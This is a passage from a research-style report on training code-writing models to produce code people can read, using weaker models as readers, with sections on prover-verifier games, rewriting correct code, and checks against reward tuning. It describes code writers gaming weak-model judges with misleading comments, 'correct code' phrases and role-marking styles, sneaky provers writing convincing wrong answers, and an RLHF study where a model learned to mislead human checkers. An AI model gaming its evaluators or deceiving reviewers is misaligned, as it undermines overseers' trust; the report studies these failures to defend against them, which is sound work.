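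The public data can shorten the list of candidates. Of the seven models that Le and colleagues tested, only SmolLM3-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had both a suitable success rate and a clear correlation with the students. Both date from 2025, so newer small models should be on the list too. Several sizes are worth trying, because the largest and smallest checkers both failed in the mathematics experiment.

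New human data is the main expense. A candidate model that guesses would agree with people on half of the pairs. A designer needs about 47 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a candidate that agrees on 70%. With 20 human answers for each of the two versions in a pair, that comes to 1,880 answers, or 157 people giving 12 each. Nobody should see both versions of a program. Even 20 answers can't reliably show which of two similarly clear versions is clearer, so the versions in most pairs should differ noticeably in clarity.

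The length check uses a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things would be related among programs of the same length. If r is the correlation between the model's success and people's success, and a and b are their correlations with length, then

partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose r is 0.40, a is −0.60 and b is −0.50. The partial correlation is then 0.10 / 0.69, or about 0.14, so most of the apparent match comes from the weaker model and people both doing worse on longer programs. Shorter code may well be easier for people, but a designer can reward it by counting lines, without running a second model.

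Length can also hide or reverse a relation. In a study cited by Wang and Barr, a model's average surprise over a whole class of code was related to experts' judgements in the opposite direction from the one expected, but the relation changed once the researchers controlled for the number of lines. The same check works for other measurements that take little compute. If a candidate agrees with people no more often than Wang and Barr's formula does, the formula is the better choice because using it doesn't require generating any text.

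The best choice of weaker model may depend on who will read the code. A model that struggles with the same code as professionals may have no trouble with code that confuses beginners, and there is little evidence on whether small models match one group better than another. If the code has to serve both groups, the designer should report each candidate model's agreement with each group separately and reject any candidate that agrees poorly with either.

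### Why a match on existing code may not last

Even if a reader's success correlates with people's on existing code, training a writer on the reader's success can break the correlation. Bad features often occur together in ordinary code. A programmer who chooses careless names may also write tangled control flow, so a reader affected only by names would still fail on much of the code that people find hard. But training could teach the writer to fix the names and leave the control flow tangled, and the reader's success would then stop predicting people's.

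This worry is realistic because, in the obfuscation results, misleading names affected the models much more than the students. Rewarding code that the weaker model can understand usually brings the biggest gains where that model is most sensitive, which may not be where people need the most help.

The match can also weaken as code improves. In the EEG study, the model's surprise tracked brain responses to known traps but not to their plain replacements. If the writer learns to avoid the traps early, it may spend the rest of training reducing surprise that has little to do with what people find difficult. It may also find styles that were not among the tested pairs, such as long tables of precomputed answers, for which nobody has measured whether the model's difficulties match people's.

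A designer can test for this cheaply before training. The writer produces eight working programs for each problem and the reader scores them. Some people then answer questions about the program with the highest score, while others get one drawn at random from the same eight. With normally distributed scores, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the reader's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with people's success on programs for the same problem, people should do better on the chosen programs by about

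0.4 × 1.42 = 0.57 standard deviations

where a standard deviation is the typical spread in people's success among programs for one problem. A much smaller gain would mean that the match is already breaking down under mild selection, and training would probably make it worse. A gain of the expected size would justify a short training run, followed by new human tests on the programs it produces.

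## Using a second model to rewrite correct code

A model trained for both correctness and legibility may lose accuracy, as happened in mathematics. Developers can instead split the work between two models. A solver is trained only for correctness, and a second model then rewrites its output to be legible without changing the answer.

### A solver and a translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee tried this on grade-school mathematics. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to get right answers, and then kept it fixed as the solver. From the same starting model they trained the rewriting model, which they call a translator. It sees a problem and the solver's solution, and its prompt assigns it one of two roles:

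- In the faithful role, it writes a convincing solution that ends in the solver's answer.
- In the sneaky role, it also sees the correct answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different one.

The verifier is a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, which learns to tell whether a solution's final answer is correct. It learns from the outputs of every round so far, and each round counts twice as much as the one before.

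The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the researchers rescale the verifier's four scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose all four versions keep the solver's answer. In the faithful role, they earn these rewards:

| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
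| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

A version that changes the answer gets −2, however convincing it is. When the solver was wrong, the translator must keep the wrong answer but loses reward for making it convincing. An unconvincing version earns even less reward, so the translator does best with a version that scores just above average.

The paper's theorem uses a simpler reward, which always rises with the verifier's score. If the verifier commits first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier gives a score of 1 to the translator's correct translations and 0 to every possible incorrect solution.

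After eight rounds, Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. That rate is less surprising given that the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it.

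The 22.3% may also overstate the loss from training one model for both goals. The single model could not reason before writing the solution the verifier read, while the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee suggest that the lack of step-by-step reasoning could be another main cause of the loss. A fairer comparison would let the single model reason privately first and show the verifier only its final solution.

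### Keeping the answer but losing a step

Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The solutions seemed to them to become shorter and more structured over the rounds. In a preliminary run with a smaller verifier of 0.5 billion parameters, they saw little improvement in legibility.

One of their examples shows how a short solution can be incomplete. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. By round 8, the faithful translator gives two steps, 42 books yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and answers 126. Readers have to add 42 and 126 themselves to tell which answer is right.

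### From the same answer to the same behaviour

A program that leaves out a necessary addition can't return the right total. But a rewrite has to preserve the program's behaviour, which is harder to check than whether two numbers match. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) defines preserved behaviour as the same outputs, exceptions (the errors a program raises), externally visible state, timing and other external effects.

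Training a rewriting model for code could go like this:

1. The solver writes a program, and the computer discards it if it fails any test.
2. The rewriting model produces several versions of the program.
3. The computer runs the original and each version on the tests and on many generated inputs. A version that behaves differently gets no reward.
4. The weaker reader explains, verifies or modifies each remaining version, and its success S is the reward.

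The rewriting model could pass step 3 by returning the program unchanged, but it would then earn only the original's S.

Comparing versions this way preserves the solver's mistakes. If the original mishandles an input that the tests don't cover, a faithful rewrite mishandles it too, though a reader may find the mistake more easily in the rewrite.

Using a second model to rewrite correct code would simplify the human trial. Versions that behave identically can share one answer key. The solver's accuracy also stays the same, so it can't distort the comparison between original and rewritten code.

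### A dense function and its rewrite

This function returns the number of days from 1 January of year 1 to 1 January of year `y`:

```python
def days_before_year(y):
    return (y := y - 1) * 1461 // 4 - y // 100 + y // 400
```

The `:=` lowers `y` by one before the rest of the line uses it, and 1461 is the number of days in four years that include a leap year. A rewriting model might produce this:

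```python
from calendar import isleap

def days_before_year(year):
    days = 0
    for earlier_year in range(1, year):
        days += 366 if isleap(earlier_year) else 365
    return days
```

The last column below is for a faulty rewrite that treats every fourth year as a leap year:

| Year tested | Dense version | Loop | Loop without the century rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,461 | 1,461 | 1,461 |
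| 2001 | 730,485 | 730,485 | 730,500 |
| 0 | −366 | 0 | 0 |

Any test with a year after 100 catches the missing century rule. The correct-looking loop passes every test with a positive year, but it returns 0 for year 0 and all earlier years. Astronomers use year 0 for the year before year 1, and the dense version handles year 0 correctly.

The range of the inputs matters more here than their number. Testing ten thousand generated years between 1 and 9999 would not reveal the difference, while testing a single year drawn from −9999 to 9999 would have an even chance of revealing it.

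### How often rewriting changes behaviour

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models simplify or speed up Python programs. They then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, a method called differential fuzzing. About 26% of the 3,538 rewrites behaved differently from the original, and simplifying was as likely to change behaviour as optimising. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 rewrites that behaved differently. A benchmark with 21 tests per problem missed about the same share as a benchmark with three tests per problem.

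Those models are old, and the best of them, GPT-4o, changed behaviour in 18.6% of cases. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026), GPT-5.1 rewrote each of 230 Java snippets for readability five times. For the 154 snippets with usable tests, 1,070 of 59,489 test runs failed, some of them because of the test setup. When the model changed a function's behaviour, it typically broke an edge case, such as an empty input, and left the rest working. The researchers did not generate extra test inputs, so they may have missed some changes in behaviour.

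GPT-5.1 also removed comments unless prompted to include them. A comment may record why the code does something odd, and comparing the behaviour of the two versions would not reveal that this information was lost. Peitek and colleagues did not measure whether people found the new versions easier to read.

Rewriting is especially common in decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into source code. Traditional decompilers are fairly accurate but produce code full of placeholder names, and language models can tidy it up. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) tested this on 291 functions from real libraries. The model LLM4Decompile raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that matched the original on every generated input from 74% to 62%.

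One example, `decode6`, converts an index into coordinates on a grid of six-column bands, the last of which can be narrower. Its ten supplied tests never reach the last band. A rewriting model merged the variables for the normal width and the current band's width. The result passed all ten tests but matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs.

More cautious rewriting broke fewer functions. A system that edited the decompiler's output in place matched the original on 69% of the functions, compared with 74% before rewriting, but it removed only 16% of the placeholder vocabulary. Strongly rewarding legibility may therefore also encourage riskier changes.

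### Proving that two programs agree

An equivalence proof covers all inputs that meet a stated condition. For the year functions, the proof works by induction. After the loop has added the first n years, the total is

1461n // 4 − n // 100 + n // 400

This is true when n is 0, and each further year adds 365 or 366 days to both sides. The argument works only if `year` is at least 1, so the proof has to include that condition. A reader can then ask whether earlier years matter.

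Language models can write such proofs for small programs. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages made for the study. The models had to split each pair into matching fragments and state what holds before and after each one. A checker tested every claim and whether the claims fit together. It accepted 56.4% of proofs at the first attempt and 80% after the models used its feedback. The two strongest models exceeded 97%.

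An ordinary written explanation is a poor substitute for the proof format. When asked to explain why two versions of a graphics loop were equivalent, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly said they were, but claimed that two variables always matched across the programs at the start of the outer loop. In one run, their values at that point were (0, 0) in one program and (5, 0) in the other, because the programs reset them at different times. With the proof format, the model found a condition that covered this case.

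*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prove automatically that refactored Rust code behaves like the original, without extra annotations from the developer. Where no proof is available, tests can at least record the original's behaviour before anyone changes it. In a case study by Smolić, Brčić and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026), models wrote nearly 16,000 lines of such tests in hours. The tests covered at most 78% of branches in critical modules.

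### Models trained to rewrite

Exact checking is easiest for formal mathematics. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a 7-billion-parameter model that shortens proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other models had written the proofs, which were correct but often hard to follow. During reinforcement learning, the reward was the fraction by which the model shortened a proof, or 0 if the new proof was invalid or longer. On one benchmark, repeated rewriting cut the average length from 334 tokens to 75.

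The reward measured length rather than legibility, and Gu and colleagues report no test with people. But they say any measure a computer can calculate reliably could replace length. One such measure could be a weaker model's success at understanding the code, averaged over several attempts.

*Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (2024) trained a model to refactor code, rewarding valid syntax, successful compilation and the presence of the intended refactoring. The reward did not include a test of the code's behaviour. In *D-LiFT*, Zou, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to improve the quality of decompiled code, and gave credit for readability only after the output passed an accuracy check. A model that rewrites code needs a reward that applies these checks in the same order.

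In *Software Engineering LLMs*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 92-billion-parameter code model on 4,572 refactorings that had passed structural and regression tests. The model's score on a refactoring benchmark rose by 18 percentage points. But 96.4% of the tasks they generated were renames, and they did not judge whether a change improved the design.

Rewriting whole projects can also be expensive. In a separate trial by Ebrahimi and colleagues, refactoring five projects with an agent cost $1,500 and took nearly 99 hours. The agent kept a change only if the tests passed and the project's CodeHealth score rose. The scores rose by 0.10 to 1.76 points on the 10-point scale.

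The best evidence from studies of people comes from decompiled code. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts analysed compiled programs with and without a language model that could summarise functions and rename variables. The model raised the novices' comprehension rate by about 98%, roughly to the experts' level, but helped the experts little. Because the model explained code as well as renaming variables, we can't tell from this study how much rewriting alone would help. The model's false suggestions misled some participants, particularly about security flaws.

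### Which version to run

The simplest choice is to deploy the rewritten program and discard the original. People then read the code that runs, so if the rewrite handles an edge case wrongly, they can find and fix the fault there.

This may be too slow when the original is dense because it is fast. To convert a million dates in 2026, the loop version of `days_before_year` would go through about two billion years, while the dense version does a few calculations per date. But the choice is not always between speed and clarity:

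```python
def days_before_year(year):
    full_years = year - 1
    leap_days = full_years // 4 - full_years // 100 + full_years // 400
    return 365 * full_years + leap_days
```

This version is fast, handles year 0 and uses names that make its arithmetic clear. The designer could encourage a rewriting model to choose it over the loop by limiting running time or by including years before 1 in the comparison.

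If no readable version is fast enough, a team can deploy the original and keep the rewrite for people to read. That is dangerous for security review, because someone who reviewed only the rewrite could approve a vulnerable program. Liu and colleagues also tested 287 functions with known vulnerabilities. In 25 cases, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on the input that triggered the flaw in the original.

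It is safer for people to edit only the readable version and have a model produce the fast one from it, with an automatic comparison of the two before each release. If a developer in a hurry fixes a fault only in the fast version, the next reviewer will read a program that no longer matches what runs. Programmers already use compilers in a similar way, but a model, unlike a compiler, doesn't apply fixed rules and may make a new mistake each time.

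A proof needs maintenance too, because a change to either program can invalidate it. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) introduces a measure of this, the share of behaviour-preserving refactorings after which an unchanged proof still passes the checker. If the proof fails, someone has to find out whether the programs now behave differently or the proof just needs repair. A team that can't do this work should keep only one version, even if it is somewhat slower or less clear.

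## When code is tuned to the weaker model instead of to people

Comparing a program's behaviour before and after a rewrite can show that the rewriting model kept its results, but not whether the new code is easier for people to understand or only for the weaker model. The weaker model's score can't show this either, because tuning the code to that model alone also raises the score.

Code can be tuned to the weaker model instead of to people in at least six ways. For most of them, researchers have measured the weakness that a code-writing model could exploit, usually by altering finished code instead of training a model to write it. The points about over-splitting and repetition rely more on reasoning than on measurement. The code examples are invented.

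### Comments that give the answer

```python
def days_in_month(y, m):
    # February: 28, or 29 in a leap year. April, June, September, November: 30. Otherwise 31.
    return 30 + (m + m // 8) % 2 - (m == 2) * (2 - (not y % (16 if not y % 25 else 4)))
```

Adding the comment exploits the explanation task, because it contains the answer to almost any question about this function. A weaker model can predict outputs or write a good description without following the last line. The comment is also misleading for month 13, where it implies 31 but the function returns 30.

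This case is hard to judge because people can use the comment too. It helps someone who only wants to know what the function returns, but it is much less help to someone who has to check or change the last line, which is as obscure as before.

In *CodeCrash* (2025), Lam, Huang and colleagues measured how much models rely on such text. They had 17 models predict the outputs of Python programs, then added comments that contradicted the code. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the comments lowered accuracy by about 13 points on average, and false messages in print statements lowered it about as much. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Three models built for reasoning were affected even less, but they used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions.

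A designer can test for this by keeping the comment and changing the code. If `m // 8` becomes `m // 9`, the function returns 30 for August. A weaker model that still predicts 31 is probably relying on the comment or on calendar facts from its training.

### Names that trigger a remembered routine

```python
def weekday(y, m, d):
    sakamoto = [0, 3, 2, 5, 0, 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2, 4]
    y -= m < 3
    return (y + y // 4 - y // 100 + y // 400 + sakamoto[m - 1] + d) % 7
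```

Sakamoto's method is a published formula for finding the day of the week, in which Sunday is 0. A model trained on many examples of it can recognize the formula by name and give the right day without doing the sum. Most people have never heard of it. If the writer ended the sum with `+ d - 1`, so that Monday is 0, a model that relied on memory would give 0 for a Sunday instead of 6.

Familiar names mainly exploit tests that ask the weaker model to explain code, although they might also make a faulty program look right to a verifier. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs with uninformative ones, which doesn't change any output. The share of outputs that models predicted correctly still fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. The researchers suggest that names help models retrieve memorised patterns.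 GPT-4o's score for summarising whole classes fell further, from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. It recognised a Minesweeper program with its original names, but without them it described the code line by line and never identified the game.

Names can also lead a model towards a wrong answer. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated programs, and the models' answers often moved towards what the new names suggested. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning removed the problem. The effect was smaller when a model could work out the answer from nearby code. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

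People also rely on names. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which descriptive names helped programmers find some defects faster and misleading cues gave them false first impressions. In the obfuscation data that Le and colleagues used, misleading names lowered beginners' accuracy from 34% to 26% and intermediate students' from 45% to 38%, while the most experienced students did better. These groups are small, but they suggest that misleading names can confuse people as well as models. The effect also varied by programming language, with the DeepSeek reasoning model losing about 20 points in JavaScript and five in Python.

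### Splitting code into trivial steps

```python
def is_leap(year):
    a = year % 4
    b = a == 0
    c = year % 100
    d = c == 0
    e = not d
    f = year % 400
    g = f == 0
    h = e or g
    return b and h
```

This is the ordinary leap-year rule, which fits on one line. A model that traces the program in writing can handle each step easily, but a person has to remember what eight letters stand for or keep looking back. The style exploits tests that ask the weaker model to predict a program's output, especially when the prompt asks for line-by-line tracing.

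One of Le and colleagues' prompts gives some indirect support. It required models to retain a fixed key while predicting an output, which barely affected their accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models fail at carrying out the logic rather than at holding information, as people do. The comparison is loose because the key stays in the prompt, where the model can refer to it freely.

Splitting code up often helps people, but in the repair experiment described earlier, meaningful subtasks helped and mechanical splitting did not. A weaker model's success at tracing code might not show which kind of splitting was used.

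### Repetition that costs the model little

```python
def day_of_year(year, month, day):
    if month == 1: return day
    if month == 2: return 31 + day
    if month == 3: return 59 + (year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)) + day
    if month == 4: return 90 + (year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)) + day
    # The same pattern continues to December.
```

A reader needs only one of these lines to predict the output for any date, so the function would score well on output prediction. It would also score well on a request to change a single month. But a reviewer has to compare ten copies of the leap-year rule. If August's copy had 40 instead of 400, the function would be right in August 2000 but wrong in August 2200, and a tired reviewer could easily miss the error.

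A person asked to predict one output would also do well here, so only a different task, such as finding a bug, would reveal the problem.

Models seem to tolerate some kinds of clumsy code. When Lam and colleagues rewrote the conditions in `if` and `while` statements into more indirect forms with the same meaning, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on average. Unused code lowered it more, by about 6.5 points. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would find the indirect conditions harder. The solutions written for the smallest mathematics checker also became repetitive, though the checker may not have scored them higher for it.

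### Phrases that sway a judge

```python
# Correct code
def day_of_year(y, m, d):
    k = 1 if y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0) else 2
    return 275 * m // 9 - k * ((m + 10) // 12) + d - 30
```

This is the faulty formula from earlier, which returns 30 for 1 February 2023 instead of 32. Because of the comment, a weaker model verifying the program may accept it without finding the fault.

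Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this with 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages. Each problem came with one correct and one wrong solution, both written by people. The researchers added superficial changes and asked models whether each program was correct. Here are the results for Python:

| Judge | Version | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
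|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| | "Correct code" comment | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| | Random names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Original | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| | "Correct code" comment | 88.1% | 51.8% |
| | Random names | 84.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| | "Correct code" comment | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| | Random names | 73.0% | 69.0% |

The random names were strings of 24 letters, and they made all three judges more likely to accept Python programs, whether or not the programs were correct. A writer rewarded by such a judge could learn to use unreadable names. Asking the judges to write test cases before judging did not remove the biases. Moon and colleagues did not test people, and some people might also trust a comment that says "correct code".

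The earlier defence against persuasive comments was to subtract the score that the weaker model gives a faulty copy of the program with the same comment. Judging by these figures, this would probably work fairly well, because the writer would gain little from the comment. The comment raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by 7.5 points and of wrong programs by 12.1, so the difference between them fell by 4.6 points. The difference fell by 3.3 points for Gemini and rose by 3.2 for Claude. This calculation is approximate because the wrong programs were separate submissions, not copies of the correct ones.

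### Styles that mark the writer's role

Suppose the writer in a prover-verifier game starts its programs like this in the helpful role:

```python
def day_of_year(year, month, day):
    """Return the position of a date within its year."""
```

and like this in the sneaky role:

```python
def day_of_year(y, m, d):
```

If 90% of the helpful programs are correct and 90% of the sneaky ones are faulty, a verifier that looks only for the description in triple quotes is right 90% of the time without checking the code. The helpful writer then earns reward for including a description and earns no more for making the rest of the program clearer.

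This exploits verification, and something similar happened in mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues found that a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round. The same test would suit code. If a tiny model can identify the role, the designer should make the two roles' styles match before training the verifier further, for instance by using the planted faults described earlier.

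### When people are misled too

Small models and people may overlook some of the same things. The evidence is weak and comes from the mathematics experiment's flawed pilot, in which people's accuracy on the sneaky solutions also fell. If the small model's weaknesses were peculiar to it, the flaws it missed would have been no harder than usual for people to see. The proposal depends on this overlap, but the overlap would also let a writer learn to deceive both.

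Training can make code both more convincing and harder to read, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward approximates people's judgements. In a pilot for their programming task, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, only slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

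Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own tests. They approved 14.3 percentage points more programs from the model after its training than before, although the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they accepted 47.9% of its programs, up from 29.6%. Nine of the ten students made more errors. The students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being less careful.

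The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The students found the logic harder to follow and relied on tests, which the programs often passed. Training on a reward can therefore make code less readable even when the reward matches people's verdicts almost as well as people match each other's.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems partway through. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. When they removed similar limits from one of the original paper's question-answering tasks and used a newer model, training improved accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of leaving it near 50%.

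The critics did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. In a forum version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the programming result. The original researchers reply there that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and they stand by their claim.

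One of the original comparisons is partly reassuring, because the model's wrong answers misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing all the tests. If that run had the same length limits, the limits alone can't explain the difference. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the study used a small model from 2024 and only ten judges.

The experiment didn't use a weaker model as the reader, so it doesn't directly test the proposal. Its main lesson is about what to ask people during training. If the researchers had asked only whether people approved of the programs, they would have recorded a 14-point improvement and missed the problem that questions with known answers revealed.

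### Checks to run during training

A held-out reader should come from a different developer's family of models, because families can have different weaknesses. These are the losses that Lam and colleagues measured on LiveCodeBench, a set of programs that people wrote for coding problems:

| Model | Comments that contradict the code | Plausible but false hints |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −7 points | −32 points |
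| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −34 points | −13 points |
| GPT-4o | −19 points | −17 points |

A writer tuned to Gemini's reliance on general comments would probably gain much less with Claude as the reader. The held-out reader must not be used to choose settings or which version of the writer to keep, or the writer will gradually become tuned to it too.

The designer can also remove the comments from each program, replace the names with neutral ones such as `var0`, and score it again. Models do worse without names even on ordinary code, so a drop in the weaker model's success suggests tuning only if it grows during training. Suppose removing comments and names lowers the weaker model's success from 50% to 46% at the start of training and from 70% to 54% later. The gain is then 20 points with the comments and names but only 8 without them, so 12 points depended on them. That may be a real benefit if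 the names are better. Showing people both versions would settle whether it is.

Renaming variables can break programs that look them up by name while running. Shen and colleagues did not rename such variables, and they compared the programs' syntax trees, which represent their structure, to confirm that only names had changed.

Neither of these checks reliably detects over-splitting or repetition, because both habits may help several models and neither depends on names or comments. To detect them, the designer can compare early and late programs for the same problem that differ in length by no more than 10%. If the weaker model does better on the late programs overall but not in these matched pairs, its gain probably came from changes in length. A strict limit on length is riskier because the writer may respond with dense code, as Chandna and colleagues suspect happened in the 2024 experiment.

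Rotating the weaker models that read the code can reduce how much the code model gains by tuning its code to one of them. The designer collects several weak models from different families and picks one at random to read each group of programs. Every program in a group needs the same reader, because otherwise a program could score well just by getting a more capable one. The held-out reader stays out of the rotation.

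The last check is a small test with people, run at several points during the model's training. They predict outputs, and some also look for a planted bug. A few others should answer from the comments and the function's signature alone. If they do as well as the people who see the whole program, the questions don't measure how well people read the code. Balepur and colleagues ran a similar check by giving 12 of their questions to two students who had not seen the code. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the answer choices did not give the answers away.

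### An invented run, and when to stop

The figures below are invented. They show how often each reader correctly predicts a program's output, with new inputs and new problems each time:

| Training step | Training reader | Held-out reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 400 | 60% | 57% | Not tested |
| 800 | 70% | 61% | 55% |
| 1,200 | 78% | 62% | Not tested |
| 1,600 | 85% | 62% | 55% |

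A designer who watched only the training reader, the model that supplies the reward, would keep training to step 1,600 and report a 35-point improvement. The held-out reader gained only 12 points, and people gained nothing.

The held-out reader gives the earliest warning. In the first 400 steps, it gained 7 points while the training reader gained 10. In the next 400, it gained only 4 while the training reader gained another 10. A reasonable rule, written down before training starts, is to pause when the held-out reader gains less than half as much as the training reader between two checkpoints, which would pause this run at step 800.

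The designer then has forty people each predict the outputs of ten programs from the start of training and ten from step 800, all for different problems. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, as assumed for the full trial, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about ±6.5 points. At two minutes per answer, the test takes participants a total of 27 hours.

Suppose the smallest gain worth having is 5 points. The rest of the rule is then:

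- If the whole interval is below 5 points, stop.
- If the whole interval is above zero and reaches 5 points or more, resume training.
- Otherwise, test more people.

If the first 40 people show no change, the interval runs from −6.5 to 6.5, which includes both zero and 5, so the designer recruits another 40. If they also show no change, the interval narrows to about −4.6 to 4.6, which excludes 5, and the designer stops the run at step 800. Another 800 steps would have used more computing and added 15 points to the training reader's score without helping human readers.

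The designer should also test people at fixed points even if the held-out reader keeps up, because both models could be improving for reasons that don't apply to people. Each test needs new participants, since practice would raise the scores. Repeated testing makes a lucky positive result more likely, so a good interim result is only a reason to continue, and the full human trial is still needed to determine whether the training worked.

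After stopping, the team should look for the cause before changing the reward. If the weaker model's gain disappears when comments are removed, the next run could hide comments from that model in half its readings. If the gain disappears when programs of equal length are compared, the team could choose different problems or a different reader task. Picking the checkpoint with the best held-out score would not help, because people did no better at any checkpoint they saw.

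### Why several models can't replace people

The human test is still needed even with a larger panel of models. Five models from five developers could all find the code easier to understand because of a trait that they share and people lack.

The earlier formula S = h + m, where h helps people and m helps only the model, makes this precise. With one reader, and on the same assumptions as before, half of the gain comes from m. Now average the scores of k readers, and let r be the correlation between their values of m. The variance of the average m, relative to that of h, is

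V = r + (1 − r) / k

and the share of the gain that helps only models is V / (1 + V). Here are some examples:

| Readers | Habits unrelated (r = 0) | Habits partly shared (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 38% |
| 20 | 5% | 34% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 33% |

If the weaker models' habits are unrelated, using a large panel of them prevents code from being tuned to those habits instead of to people. If the habits are partly shared, at least a third of the improvement will still come from fitting them, however many models are on the panel. Training could increase that share, because exploiting a habit common to every model earns the most reward.

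The same comments can mislead different models. Contradictory comments lowered the accuracy of all 17 models that Lam and colleagues tested, though by widely varying amounts. The "correct code" comment made all three judges in the table above more lenient. With it, GPT-4o accepted 49% of the wrong Python programs, Gemini 48% and Claude 35%. If their errors were independent, about 8% of the wrong programs would pass all three judges, but that figure could be as high as 35% if they tended to err on the same programs. Unanimous approval would then be much weaker evidence than it seems.

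Measuring r for the features that matter requires human data, because without it nobody can tell whether the models share a habit or the code is really clearer. The close agreement between weak models' rankings reported earlier could also reflect either one. In the invented run, the held-out reader's 12-point gain was real, but people showed no measurable gain. A panel of models is therefore most useful for deciding when to run the next test with people.
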